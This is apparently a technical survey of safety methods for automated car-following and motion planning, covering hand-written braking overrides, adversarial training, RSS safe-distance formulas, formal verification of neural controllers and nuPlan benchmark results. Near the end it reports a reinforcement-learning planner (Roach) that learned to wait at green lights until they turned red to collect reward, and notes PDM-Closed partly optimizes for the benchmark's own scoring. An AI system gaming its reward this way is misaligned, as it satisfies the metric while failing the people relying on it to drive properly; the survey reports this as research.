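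Knowing that a crash was avoidable isn't enough to decide who is to blame for it. A human driver who kept speeding up and braking in order to get hit would surely bear some of the blame, and few drivers do this. But a leader can innocently speed up and brake in the same way when it leaves one traffic jam and reaches the next. In June 2026, a UN forum approved global rules that require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A competent driver doesn't accelerate towards a car that is braking hard, so by that standard the flaw counts against the model whatever the leader's motives.

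### The braking rule

Engineers call a hand-written override of this kind a safety cage. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how to verify machine learning in cars, describes a cage that detects unfamiliar inputs and hands control to conventional software. The simpler Surrey cage checks only headway and time to collision (TTC), each of which sets a minimum level of braking between 0 (none) and 1 (full).

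| Headway $h$ (s) | Minimum braking | TTC (s) | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 | 0 | above 2.5 | 0 |
| above 1.0, up to 1.6 | $1 - 0.5h$ | above 1.5, up to 2.5 | $1.25 - 0.5\,\text{TTC}$ |
| above 0.5, up to 1.0 | $1.5 - h$ | above 1.0, up to 1.5 | $2 - \text{TTC}$ |
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 1.0 or less | 1 |

The car applies the largest of three values: the two minimums and the network's own braking.

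$$b = \max\left(b_{h},\ b_{\text{TTC}},\ b_{\text{network}}\right)$$

For example, if a follower at 25 m/s is 20 m behind a leader at 15 m/s, the headway is 0.8 s and the time to collision is 2 s. The headway gives a braking level of $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$, and the time to collision gives $1.25 - 1 = 0.25$. The larger value applies, so the car brakes at 70 per cent of its maximum unless the network is already braking harder.

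Kuutti and colleagues first tried the rule in 2019 on a deliberately small imitation network with ten neurons. Without the rule, the network crashed six times in ten hours. When the leader braked hard, the network began to slow down, then reached inputs unlike its training data and accelerated until it hit the leader. With the rule, it had no collisions, and the rule acted for only 14.4 s. The researchers then retrained the network with those interventions added to its training data, after which the rule acted for 198 time steps instead of 360.

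None of the group's papers tests the trained leader against a follower that uses the rule, so whether the rule would have prevented the 11,227 collisions has to be calculated. In the earlier example, with the follower at 29 m/s and the leader at 12 m/s, the rule makes the follower start braking at a gap of 46 m. If full braking is 8 m/s², or as much as the road allows when that is less, the follower slows to the leader's speed with 3 to 4 m to spare even on the most slippery road.

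The rule works less well when the leader is stationary. A car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop under full braking, but at that distance the rule requires only about 31 per cent of full braking. The car would crash unless the network braked harder by itself. The Surrey tests did not include this case, because the leader never drove slower than 12 m/s.

### Training with the rule and testing without it

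Zhu and colleagues kept a braking rule on throughout training, so it was unclear whether their follower had learned to avoid crashes without it. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained DDPG followers for 5,000 episodes with and without the rule, then tested them with it switched off. Training with the rule also deducted 0.1 from the reward at every step in which the follower breached a safety cage, while ideal following earned about 1 point per step, so training also favored staying clear of the thresholds.

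| Network | Training | Collisions in 120 tests | Minimum headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | without the rule | 0 | 1.53 |
| Large | with the rule | 0 | 1.69 |
| Small | without the rule | 120 | 0 |
| Small | with the rule | 0 | 0.79 |

The large network, which has three hidden layers and an LSTM, learned to drive safely without the rule, crashing 30 times in training but never in the tests. Training with the rule prevented those 30 crashes, which would matter if someone trained a real car this way. The benefit to the trained network is less clear. With the rule, its minimum headway was slightly longer, but its smallest gap was 13.4 m, compared with 15.3 m without it.

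The small network, which has one hidden layer and no LSTM, learned to follow only when it was trained with the rule. Without the rule, its average relative speed in the tests was 4.6 m/s, compared with 0.03 m/s for the others. Its crashes probably kept cutting the training episodes short. The 120 crashes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from a single trained network, and repeating reinforcement learning can give quite different results.

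Kuutti and colleagues then trained new leaders to make each network crash, again with the rule off. Both large networks kept a safe distance, but the small network trained without the rule still crashed. The small network trained with the rule avoided collisions, although its minimum headway fell considerably when the leader could slow to 12 m/s.

### The cost of braking early

Kuutti and colleagues tuned the rule's thresholds to avoid unnecessary braking. The rule never intervened in ten hours of driving by the larger imitation model, which they take as a sign that the tuning worked. But that model aimed for a headway of 2 s and never dropped below 1.74 s, so it never reached the 1.6 s threshold.

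Many drivers follow more closely than the rule allows. In the freeway data used by Zhu and colleagues, headways were most often around 1.26 s, at which the rule requires 37 per cent braking. The headway part of the rule does not account for relative speed. If the leader is pulling away and the headway is 1.5 s, the rule still requires 25 per cent braking, although the gap would grow without it. The required braking also jumps from zero to 20 per cent when the headway falls to 1.6 s.

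The simulated road had one lane and two cars, so no other car could cut in. On a real motorway, a car might merge 36 m ahead of a follower when both are travelling at 30 m/s. The headway is then 1.2 s and the rule requires 40 per cent braking, which the driver behind may not be ready for. Under a UN regulation on automatic emergency braking, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, such a system "shall take no action in normal driving". The Surrey rule would constantly break that requirement in dense traffic.

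Lowering the headway threshold to 1 s would avoid braking for this merging car, but it would also remove protection in the example with the follower at 29 m/s and the leader at 12 m/s. Braking there would start only with the time-to-collision part, at a gap of 42.5 m, and build up from zero, which is too late on the most slippery road. A rule that calculated the braking needed, instead of using a fixed headway, could distinguish the two situations.

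### Training followers against the adversary

The obvious next step is to train the follower against the trained leader. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, retrained the imitation model while the leader kept learning to cause collisions. They penalized the follower for departing from the original model's actions so that it would not forget ordinary driving. They then trained five new leaders against each finished follower. The last column gives the average number of collisions per 2,500 episodes.

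| Follower's training | Mean headway, ordinary tests (s) | Collisions, ordinary tests | Collisions, new leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation model | 1.99 | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed leader, no penalty | 21.08 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed leader | 3.30 | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning leader | 2.02 | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 learning leaders | 1.99 | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning leaders | 1.99 | 0 | 320 |

The follower in the second row never collides because it stays almost 600 m behind the leader. With the penalty but still only one fixed leader, the follower learned to counter that leader's habits and crashed in nearly every episode with new leaders. With 25 leaders learning at once, collisions fell by 90 per cent and ordinary driving was unchanged. Results were worse with 50 leaders, perhaps because the total number of episodes stayed the same, so each leader got fewer.

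*Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) instead uses the last second before each of more than 11,000 recorded collisions as examples of what not to do. The network learns one distribution of actions from safe driving and another from these crashes, and training pushes the first away from the second. Five new adversarial lead cars caused no collisions with the trained follower. The follower brakes when the lead car brakes, even at headways above 2 s, which the original model failed to do.

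Training on crash data explains only part of the improvement. A network of the same general type, trained only on safe driving, had 63 collisions with new leaders, compared with 800 for the original model, and the paper does not explain why. That network also crashed once in ordinary driving, which the finished follower did not. The finished follower had drawbacks, though. Its minimum headway in ordinary driving was 1.13 s instead of 1.74 s, and it sometimes braked as the leader began to accelerate, then rushed to catch up. Five leaders failed to make it crash, but proving that no crash is possible would take an exhaustive search.

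Newer work applies the idea to whole traffic scenes with steering and junctions. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), surrounding cars learn to cause failures, and the driving model then learns to withstand them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) alternates between training the two sides and rewards the adversary for anything that lowers the driving model's reward, including stalling or leaving the road. Averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms, this training cut the crash rate from 20.9 to 15.9 per cent in replayed traffic, and from 37.4 to 28.9 per cent against the adversary. The remaining rates are high partly because the scenes are hard, as the IDM also crashed in 19 per cent of replayed scenes. In rare, dangerous situations taken from real recordings, the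 average minimum time to collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 s when the surrounding traffic could react. An adversary that always chose the worst attack gave poorer results than one that also tried milder attacks, probably because it overwhelmed the driving model early in training.

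## Proving that a neural cruise controller keeps a safe distance

A proof of safety must cover every state the follower can reach, including those no trained leader has produced. The proof starts from a formula for the smallest gap at which the follower can still stop in time, however hard the leader brakes.

### The minimum safe distance

The best-known formula of this kind is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

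Suppose the leader brakes as hard as it can, at $b_l$. It stops after $v_l^2/2b_l$. The follower needs a time $\rho$ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at $a_\rho$ until then. It covers $v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_\rho\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v + a_\rho\rho$. Then it brakes at $b$, the weakest braking it can rely on. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

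$$s_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_\rho\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a_\rho\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

(*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the same formula, but its text wrongly attributes the acceleration to the car in front.)

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its reaction time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 15.25 m while reacting and 120.1 m while braking, and the leader travels 56.25 m before stopping. The minimum gap is therefore about 79 m, a headway of 2.6 s. The other rows change one value at a time.

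| Case | Minimum gap (m) | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 79 | 2.6 |
| Reaction time 0.6 s | 84 | 2.8 |
| No acceleration while reacting | 71 | 2.4 |
| Leader brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 45 | 1.5 |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 19 | 0.6 |
| Follower brakes at only 3 m/s² | 119 | 4.0 |

About 60 of the 79 m come from the assumption that the follower brakes half as hard as the leader. The braking rule that Zhu and colleagues used in 2020 has the same form but assumes that both cars brake equally hard, so it allowed much shorter gaps.

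Safety depends on how a car responds as well as on its distance from the car ahead. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. Here, the condition is a gap above the minimum and the response is braking. The response must prevent collisions whenever it starts from a state that meets the condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for cars in one lane with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion.

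### The complaint that RSS is too cautious

At 30 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars with 79 m gaps carries about 1,280 cars an hour, compared with about 2,040 at the IDM's usual headway of 1.6 s. On a busy motorway, other drivers would probably move into a 79 m gap, and the follower would have to drop back again.

In *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals*, Lin and Li (2023) attribute wasted space between vehicles to the assumption that the follower always brakes less hard than the leader. They point out that this wastes the most space when a light car follows a heavy lorry, because the car can brake harder.

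Assuming that the follower has weaker brakes is still useful, because without that assumption a comparison of stopping distances can miss a collision. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the lorry brakes at 4 m/s², and the car behind it brakes at 8 m/s² one second later. The lorry needs 112.5 m to stop and the car only 86.25 m, so the comparison would allow a gap of zero. But the gap shrinks by 4 m over the first two seconds before it widens again, so a car that started less than 4 m behind would hit the lorry while both were still moving. Lin and Li instead check the gap throughout the braking manoeuvre. Their cars also exchange data by radio, which can cut the total delay to 0.2 s.

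Safe-distance rules are cautious largely because designers don't know how hard each car can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs data about both cars, the road and the conditions, and that uncertainty in these makes it hard to guarantee safety and still let the car drive freely. Assuming the worst for every value makes the gap very long, but if the designer assumes typical values instead, the guarantee no longer holds when conditions are worse than that.

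In a hand-written model from 2025, Jin tried to combine a safety proof with ordinary driving. At every moment, the follower calculates where both cars would stop if the leader began to brake at a moderate, constant rate. If that leaves enough room, the follower drives normally, with a headway of about 1.6 s. Otherwise, it brakes just hard enough to stop at the minimum spacing. In a simulation, it approached a stationary car at about 108 km/h and stopped within 302 m, braking at no more than 1.6 m/s². This is much closer to human driving than the IDM's very early braking. However, the braking starts abruptly because the model does not limit jerk.

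The model can follow more closely than RSS because its safety guarantee is weaker. Jin assumes that the leader brakes no harder than the follower can, and limits the follower's braking to a comfortable 1.67 m/s². The work does not cover emergencies. If both cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 50 m and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that reacts after one second must brake at 5.9 m/s² to avoid a crash, more than three times the model's limit.

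The proof also has a gap. Jin assumes that the follower can brake at least as hard as the leader, but one step requires the opposite, so the proof as written covers only cars that can brake equally hard. For example, suppose a follower that can brake at up to 3 m/s² is travelling at 25 m/s, at the minimum spacing behind a leader that can brake at up to 1.5 m/s² and is travelling at 20 m/s. This state meets all the model's conditions, but the spacing still shrinks.

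### From a safety envelope to a test for a network

A safety envelope is the set of actions from which the follower can still avoid a collision under stated assumptions. The version for cruise control in Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, is simple because the leader keeps a constant speed. Let $B$ be the hardest braking available and $T$ the longest time between two decisions. A state is safe if

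$$s > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s \ge \frac{\Delta v^2}{2B}$$

In a safe state the follower may always brake fully. It may choose another relative acceleration $a$ (positive when it opens the gap) only if the state will still be safe after $T$ seconds:

$$s + \Delta v\,T + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(\Delta v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

A further condition keeps the gap from reaching zero in between.

For example, let $B$ be 8 m/s² and $T$ be 0.1 s, with the follower closing in at 10 m/s. At a gap of 7.5 m, it may hold its speed because the gap after one step will be 6.5 m, more than the 6.25 m it needs. It may not accelerate at 2 m/s², because the gap would then be 6.49 m, less than the 6.50 m it would need. At a gap of 7 m, it must brake at about 2 m/s² or more.

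Every permitted action leads from one safe state to another. By induction, a follower that starts in a safe state and takes only permitted actions never crashes, however long the trip. Teuber and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X for any values of $B$ and $T$. The remaining question is whether the network ever chooses an action outside the envelope when in a safe state. A computer can answer this from the network's weights, without simulating any trips.

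*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes three uses of an envelope. A monitor can check each action as the car drives and override a forbidden one with a fallback such as braking. The Surrey safety cage works this way, but with hand-chosen thresholds. A shield removes the forbidden actions and lets the network choose among the rest. If a network rates accelerating highest, holding speed second and braking last, and the envelope forbids accelerating, the monitor brakes while the shield may hold speed. The shield can also operate during training.

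Neither method requires knowledge of how the network works, so the network's size hardly matters. The third use, proof before deployment, requires searching the whole network, but a network that passes can drive without a monitor. If the network fails, the search locates the faults, including ones that simulation cannot show.

### Unsafe regions in a neural cruise controller

Teuber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two cruise controllers, one with two layers of 64 neurons and the other with four. Both take the gap and the relative speed as inputs. They then searched all gaps from 0 to 100 and all relative speeds from −200 to 200 for safe states in which the network leaves the envelope. The searches took between 47 seconds and five minutes.

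The larger network was unsafe. About 3 per cent of its inputs led to forbidden actions, and simulations started from those inputs produced crashes. In one simulation, the network made a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 while closing in at about 25. The 3 per cent is a share of possible states, not of driving time, so a network could drive for hours without entering any of the unsafe ones.

The search returns every unsafe region, so it also shows where more training would help. Teuber and colleagues retrained the larger network, starting about 13 per cent of the runs in those regions, and repeated the process once. The retrained network was safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. They suggest using an emergency brake for those cases, so the finished design would still contain a very small hand-written rule.

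Other methods did much worse on this problem. Tools that track all possible trajectories forward in time could certify at most 0.1 s of driving, and only for 0.009 per cent of the states. General-purpose solvers gave no answer, ran out of memory, or reached the 12-hour time limit.

However, the certificate applies to a problem far from real driving. The leader never brakes, which leaves out the main danger in car-following. The maximum braking is also set to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about twelve times what a car can do on a dry road. A follower closing in at 25 m/s would count as safe at a gap of 3.1 m, whereas a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 39 m. The formulas also hold for realistic values, but the network would need to be retrained and checked again.

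Network size is another limit. The largest networks the group had verified by 2024 had 270 neurons and issued advice for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they check only tiny regions around individual inputs, and a safety proof has to cover every input. Size is less of an obstacle for car-following, since a network with two or three inputs can be small. A bigger problem is that the tool accepts only feed-forward networks, so it cannot check an LSTM such as RACER.

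Researchers are now applying more general tools to this problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to turn common questions about controllers, including which states they can reach, into problems for an existing network verifier. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to two competitions, VNN-COMP and ARCH-COMP, whose reports track progress in verifying neural networks and the systems they control.

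### Two highway controllers that passed their simulations

Prebet and colleagues addressed the case where the leader brakes. Their envelope permits an acceleration if the follower can hold it until its next decision, then brake at its guaranteed minimum, and still stop behind a leader that brakes as hard as possible. This is the RSS calculation with the planned acceleration instead of the worst-case one. The reaction time and braking force may vary within bounds during the trip.

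They applied it to a published challenge that included a written specification, an open-source simulator called highway-env, and trained networks. The networks did not match the specification, in which "brake" means that the car slows down. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowers a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s responds by accelerating to 15 m/s. A proof based on the written specification would not have applied to these networks.

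Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that could brake, hold its speed or accelerate directly. A 3.6-hour search found about 15,000 unsafe regions. In simulations started from these regions, the follower crashed 538 times behind a leader controlled by the IDM, and it could have avoided all of these crashes by braking. When the leader made an emergency stop, the follower crashed 3,593 times.

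They attribute the failures largely to the simulator. The other cars in it follow the IDM, which rarely brakes sharply, so the network's training included almost no emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the follower full braking power, although the specification allows for less, and it started runs from a narrow set of situations.

They trained the second network differently, this time starting most runs from states in which a crash was avoidable and giving a car a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make the search easier. The new network completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking leader without a crash.

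The search still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced 4,852 crashes behind an IDM leader and 8,713 behind a braking one. Because these runs began where the network was known to fail, the counts can't be read as crash rates. They also can't be compared with the first network's counts, because this search included up to five cars. But the crashes show that 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence of safety. Even by ordinary statistics, a network with that record could still crash in up to about 3 of every 1,000 runs.

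The override and the shield worked much better than retraining. Prebet and colleagues tested them on the first network in 1,000 runs where the leader performed emergency braking and the follower was limited to its weakest braking. Every run started from a state where a crash was avoidable.

| Controller | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with override | 0% | 16.47 |
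| Network with shield | 0% | 16.47 |

The equal rewards suggest that the shield's greater freedom brought little benefit here. The shield held the car's speed in 6.3 per cent of the time steps, and the override never did. The test is also close to the best case for both, since the leader makes an emergency stop in every run, which is what the envelope was designed for. The test therefore cannot show how much either would disturb ordinary driving, which matters as much for a real car.

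### When the simulator and the proof disagree

In 181 of the crashes behind an IDM leader and 40 of those behind a braking leader, the second network's follower would have crashed even if it had braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator caused these crashes by moving the cars in steps that were too coarse, and the crashes disappeared with finer steps.

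Such an error can add a metre to the stopping distance. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 40 m. If a simulator updates the car's position every tenth of a second using its speed at the start of that interval, the car stops after 41 m, so it would hit a stationary car 40.5 m ahead. In almost all of these cases, the network's own choice of action still led to a crash with the finer steps, so the network was also unsafe.

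An earlier study shows that whether a controller is judged safe can depend on how the car is modelled. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) present a tool that calculates all the states a network-controlled car can reach within a fixed time. They tested a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The follower starts at about 30 m/s, roughly 60 m behind a leader that suddenly brakes at 5 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 s, which is 52 m in total at the start. The controller counts as unsafe if the gap can fall below this limit, even without a crash.

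| Leader's starting speed (m/s) | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | safe | unsafe |
| 28 to 29 | safe | unsafe |
| 27 to 28 | safe | unsafe |
| 26 to 27 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 25 to 26 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 24 to 25 | unsafe | unsafe |

Tran and colleagues trained the network with the linear model, which lacks the small friction term in the nonlinear model. They conclude that a controller trained in simulation may fail in a real car because the simulation never matches the car exactly.

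The conclusion is sensible, but friction is a doubtful explanation for this result. At 30 m/s, the friction term slows each car by only about 0.045 m/s². It also slows the faster car slightly more, which should widen the gap if the network's commands stay the same. Either the linear model passed with almost no margin, or something else contributed. The treatment of time may be a factor, since the linear analysis uses 0.1-second steps and the nonlinear one uses continuous time.

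### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs assume that the gap and both speeds are known exactly. In the 79 m example, a sensor that reads the leader's speed as 31 m/s instead of 30 makes the calculated minimum gap 3.8 m too short. A designer can add a margin to cover errors of known size, but not to cover a radar that fails to detect the leader.

They also assume a maximum reaction time. Each extra tenth of a second adds almost 5 m in the same example. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the car, where a slow connection would lengthen the reaction time.

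The safety proof applies only if the assumed braking limits hold in the current road conditions. If ice reduces the follower's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the leader is still on dry road, the minimum gap rises from 79 to 119 m, and a car that kept 79 m can crash while following its rule. Prebet and colleagues let the braking force vary, but only above a fixed minimum.

These proofs assume a single straight lane and a follower that starts in a safe state. If a car merges 36 m ahead at the same speed, the gap is below the follower's 79 m minimum, and the guarantee does not hold until the gap is large enough again. RSS deals with this partly as a question of blame. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* explains that the goal of RSS is for a car never to cause an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. If the merging driver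 then brakes hard and the cars collide, the follower may have obeyed every rule in the model.

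## Rule-based and learned drivers in planning benchmarks

Those proofs cover cars following one another in a single lane. On a real road, a car also has to steer, choose a lane and handle junctions. The program that decides all this is called a planner. Planning benchmarks test many planners on the same recorded traffic, which allows a broader comparison of hand-written and learned planners.

### nuPlan and its scores

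The nuPlan benchmark contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe its two kinds of test. The open-loop score compares the path a planner proposes with the path the human took. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations in which the planner controls the car. In one version, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the other, the IDM sets the speed of the surrounding cars, which keep to the centre of their lanes, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

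The closed-loop score for one scenario is a weighted average, multiplied by penalty factors $m_i$:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5\,S_{\text{TTC}} + 5\,S_{\text{progress}} + 4\,S_{\text{speed limit}} + 2\,S_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

Each $S$ lies between 0 and 1. The factors $m_i$ fall to 0 or 0.5 when the planner is at fault in a collision, leaves the road, drives against the traffic or makes hardly any progress. A planner that covers 80 per cent of the human driver's distance and does everything else right scores 94, but it scores 0 if it runs into another car.

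A near miss lowers the score by at most 5/16, through the time-to-collision term. Luo, Jiang and colleagues object in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) that this makes the safety judgement close to pass or fail and hides large differences between drives that end without a crash.

### The IDM against learned planners

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on Val14, a selection of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The IDM was over twenty years old by then.

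| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The IDM was the worst of these planners at predicting what the human would do, yet it drove better than all four learned ones. In one scenario it took a different lane from the human driver, which greatly lowered its open-loop score but caused no problems in the simulation. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop its small errors built up until the car left the road.

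PDM-Open is a small network that Dauner and colleagues wrote as a baseline. Its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, so it cannot brake for a car ahead. It still had the best open-loop score, so that score depends very little on how a planner reacts to traffic. The rule-based IDM gives similar evidence. When Dauner and colleagues cut its maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop scores fell to 66 and 54.

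The IDM's lead depends on which learned planner it is compared with and who trained that planner. PlanCNN was only three to five points behind. On the official nuPlan leaderboard, a version of Urban Driver supplied by the benchmark's team scored 70 and 68 in closed loop, compared with 75 and 72 for that team's IDM.

### How PDM-Closed extends the IDM

A single IDM has one target speed, and Dauner and colleagues found that any fixed choice was too aggressive in some scenarios and too slow in others. PDM-Closed tries several and picks one:

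1. It predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
2. It runs the IDM with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, along the centre line and along two paths a metre to either side. This gives 15 proposals.
3. It simulates each proposal for four seconds.
4. It scores the results for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and selects the best.
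5. If even the best proposal would cause a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop instead.

The score in IDM traffic falls from 92 to 86 without the predictions, to 88 without the choice of speeds, and to 89 without the sideways shifts.

The two-second limit suits city driving. Suppose the best proposal approaches a stationary car at a steady 15 m/s, about the highest speed in nuPlan. The emergency stop begins 30 m away, and braking at 3.75 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. At 30 m/s, the stop would begin 60 m away and require braking at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of a car on a dry road.

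PDM-Closed scores its proposals with a formula much like nuPlan's own, so it partly optimizes for the test, which weakens the comparison. That probably isn't the main reason for its success. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) presents a rule-based planner with its own scoring formula, and the planner scored 90.0 on the same scenarios in replayed traffic, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed.

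The 2023 nuPlan competition also scored open-loop prediction, so Dauner and colleagues added a network to PDM-Closed and won. In their final version, the network adjusts only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller never uses. This change doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without affecting how the car drove. Letting the network adjust the whole path lowered the closed-loop score in IDM traffic from 92 to 58.

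### Traffic that also drives by the IDM

In nuPlan's reactive test, the surrounding cars also follow the IDM, which may favour planners built on the same equation. These cars stay in the middle of their lanes and respond only to the vehicle in front, so PDM-Closed can predict them easily. Dauner and colleagues call this traffic unrealistically passive. The recorded human drive scores only 80 in this test because the recording cannot react when IDM cars go somewhere the real cars did not.

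This can't explain the whole result, since the IDM also beat the learned planners in replayed human traffic. But replayed cars do not react to the planner, so neither version reproduces real traffic accurately.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with a learned traffic model, a diffusion model that starts from random paths and refines them step by step into plausible ones. They ran each planner in both kinds of traffic, on randomly chosen scenarios and on a hard set.

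| Planner | Type | Random: IDM traffic | Random: learned traffic | Hard: IDM traffic | Hard: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rules | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 60.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 56.5 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| RasterModel | learned | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| PlanTF | learned | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
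| Diffusion Planner | learned | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The objection was partly right. In learned traffic, both rule-based planners lost points and four of the five learned planners gained. PDM-Closed fell from first place among these planners to third on the hard set, behind the two newest learned planners, but stayed first on the random set. The older learned planners still scored below the plain IDM on both sets, so the 2023 finding about them holds.

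The hard set is also an unfavourable place to judge PDM-Closed. According to Look, its makers chose scenarios in which PDM-Closed does badly.

Peng and colleagues also report how often each planner scored above zero, meaning it avoided a serious collision and the other major failures. On the hard set in learned traffic, Diffusion Planner did so in 84.2 per cent of scenarios, PDM-Closed in 80.9 per cent and PlanTF in 79.4 per cent. PlanTF's higher score than PDM-Closed therefore comes from the scenarios in which both avoided these failures, where PlanTF averages about 92 points and PDM-Closed about 83.

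The learned traffic may have its own bias. The model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the planner's car, and the rest repeat the recording. A planner trained to imitate the recorded drivers will tend to keep its car near where the original car was when the other drivers responded to it, which could explain part of the planner's gain.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Most of these learned planners were trained only on recorded states. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) tested how much that matters by training the same kind of network, with no braking rule, in two ways. The open-loop version learned from recordings alone, while the closed-loop version also drove in simulation, where it drifted off the recorded path and learned to return to it.

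In the test, each model drove for six seconds among replayed traffic and replanned at fixed intervals. The table gives the share of drives with a collision for the nuScenes dataset and a busy Frankfurt junction in the DeepScenario dataset.

| New plan every | nuScenes: open-loop training | nuScenes: closed-loop training | Junction: open-loop training | Junction: closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
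| 6 s (one plan only) | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

At the junction, the open-loop model crashed ten times as often when it replanned every half second as when it never replanned, although checking the road more often should reduce crashes. Each new plan started from a state that the model's own errors had produced, so the increase in crashes is a direct measure of compounding error. On nuScenes, the two models had the same average distance from the recorded path at every interval, so that measure did not show the difference in collisions.

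Closed-loop training helped a great deal, but the model still collided in 2 per cent of six-second drives, or once every five minutes of driving. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable because the other cars did not react. The model also got worse at half-second intervals, and planners in nuPlan update even more often, at ten times a second.

### A reward for finishing the route

Reinforcement learning takes closed-loop training further, since the planner learns entirely from its own driving. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a planner with this reward at each step:

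$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car covers in that step. The factors $p_t$ drop below 1 while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the run, and $T$ then subtracts one more point.

Jaeger and colleagues wanted to avoid rewards that prescribe how to drive. An earlier planner, Roach, was rewarded for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules, and that speed was zero at red lights. Some versions learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing still would then be rewarded again.

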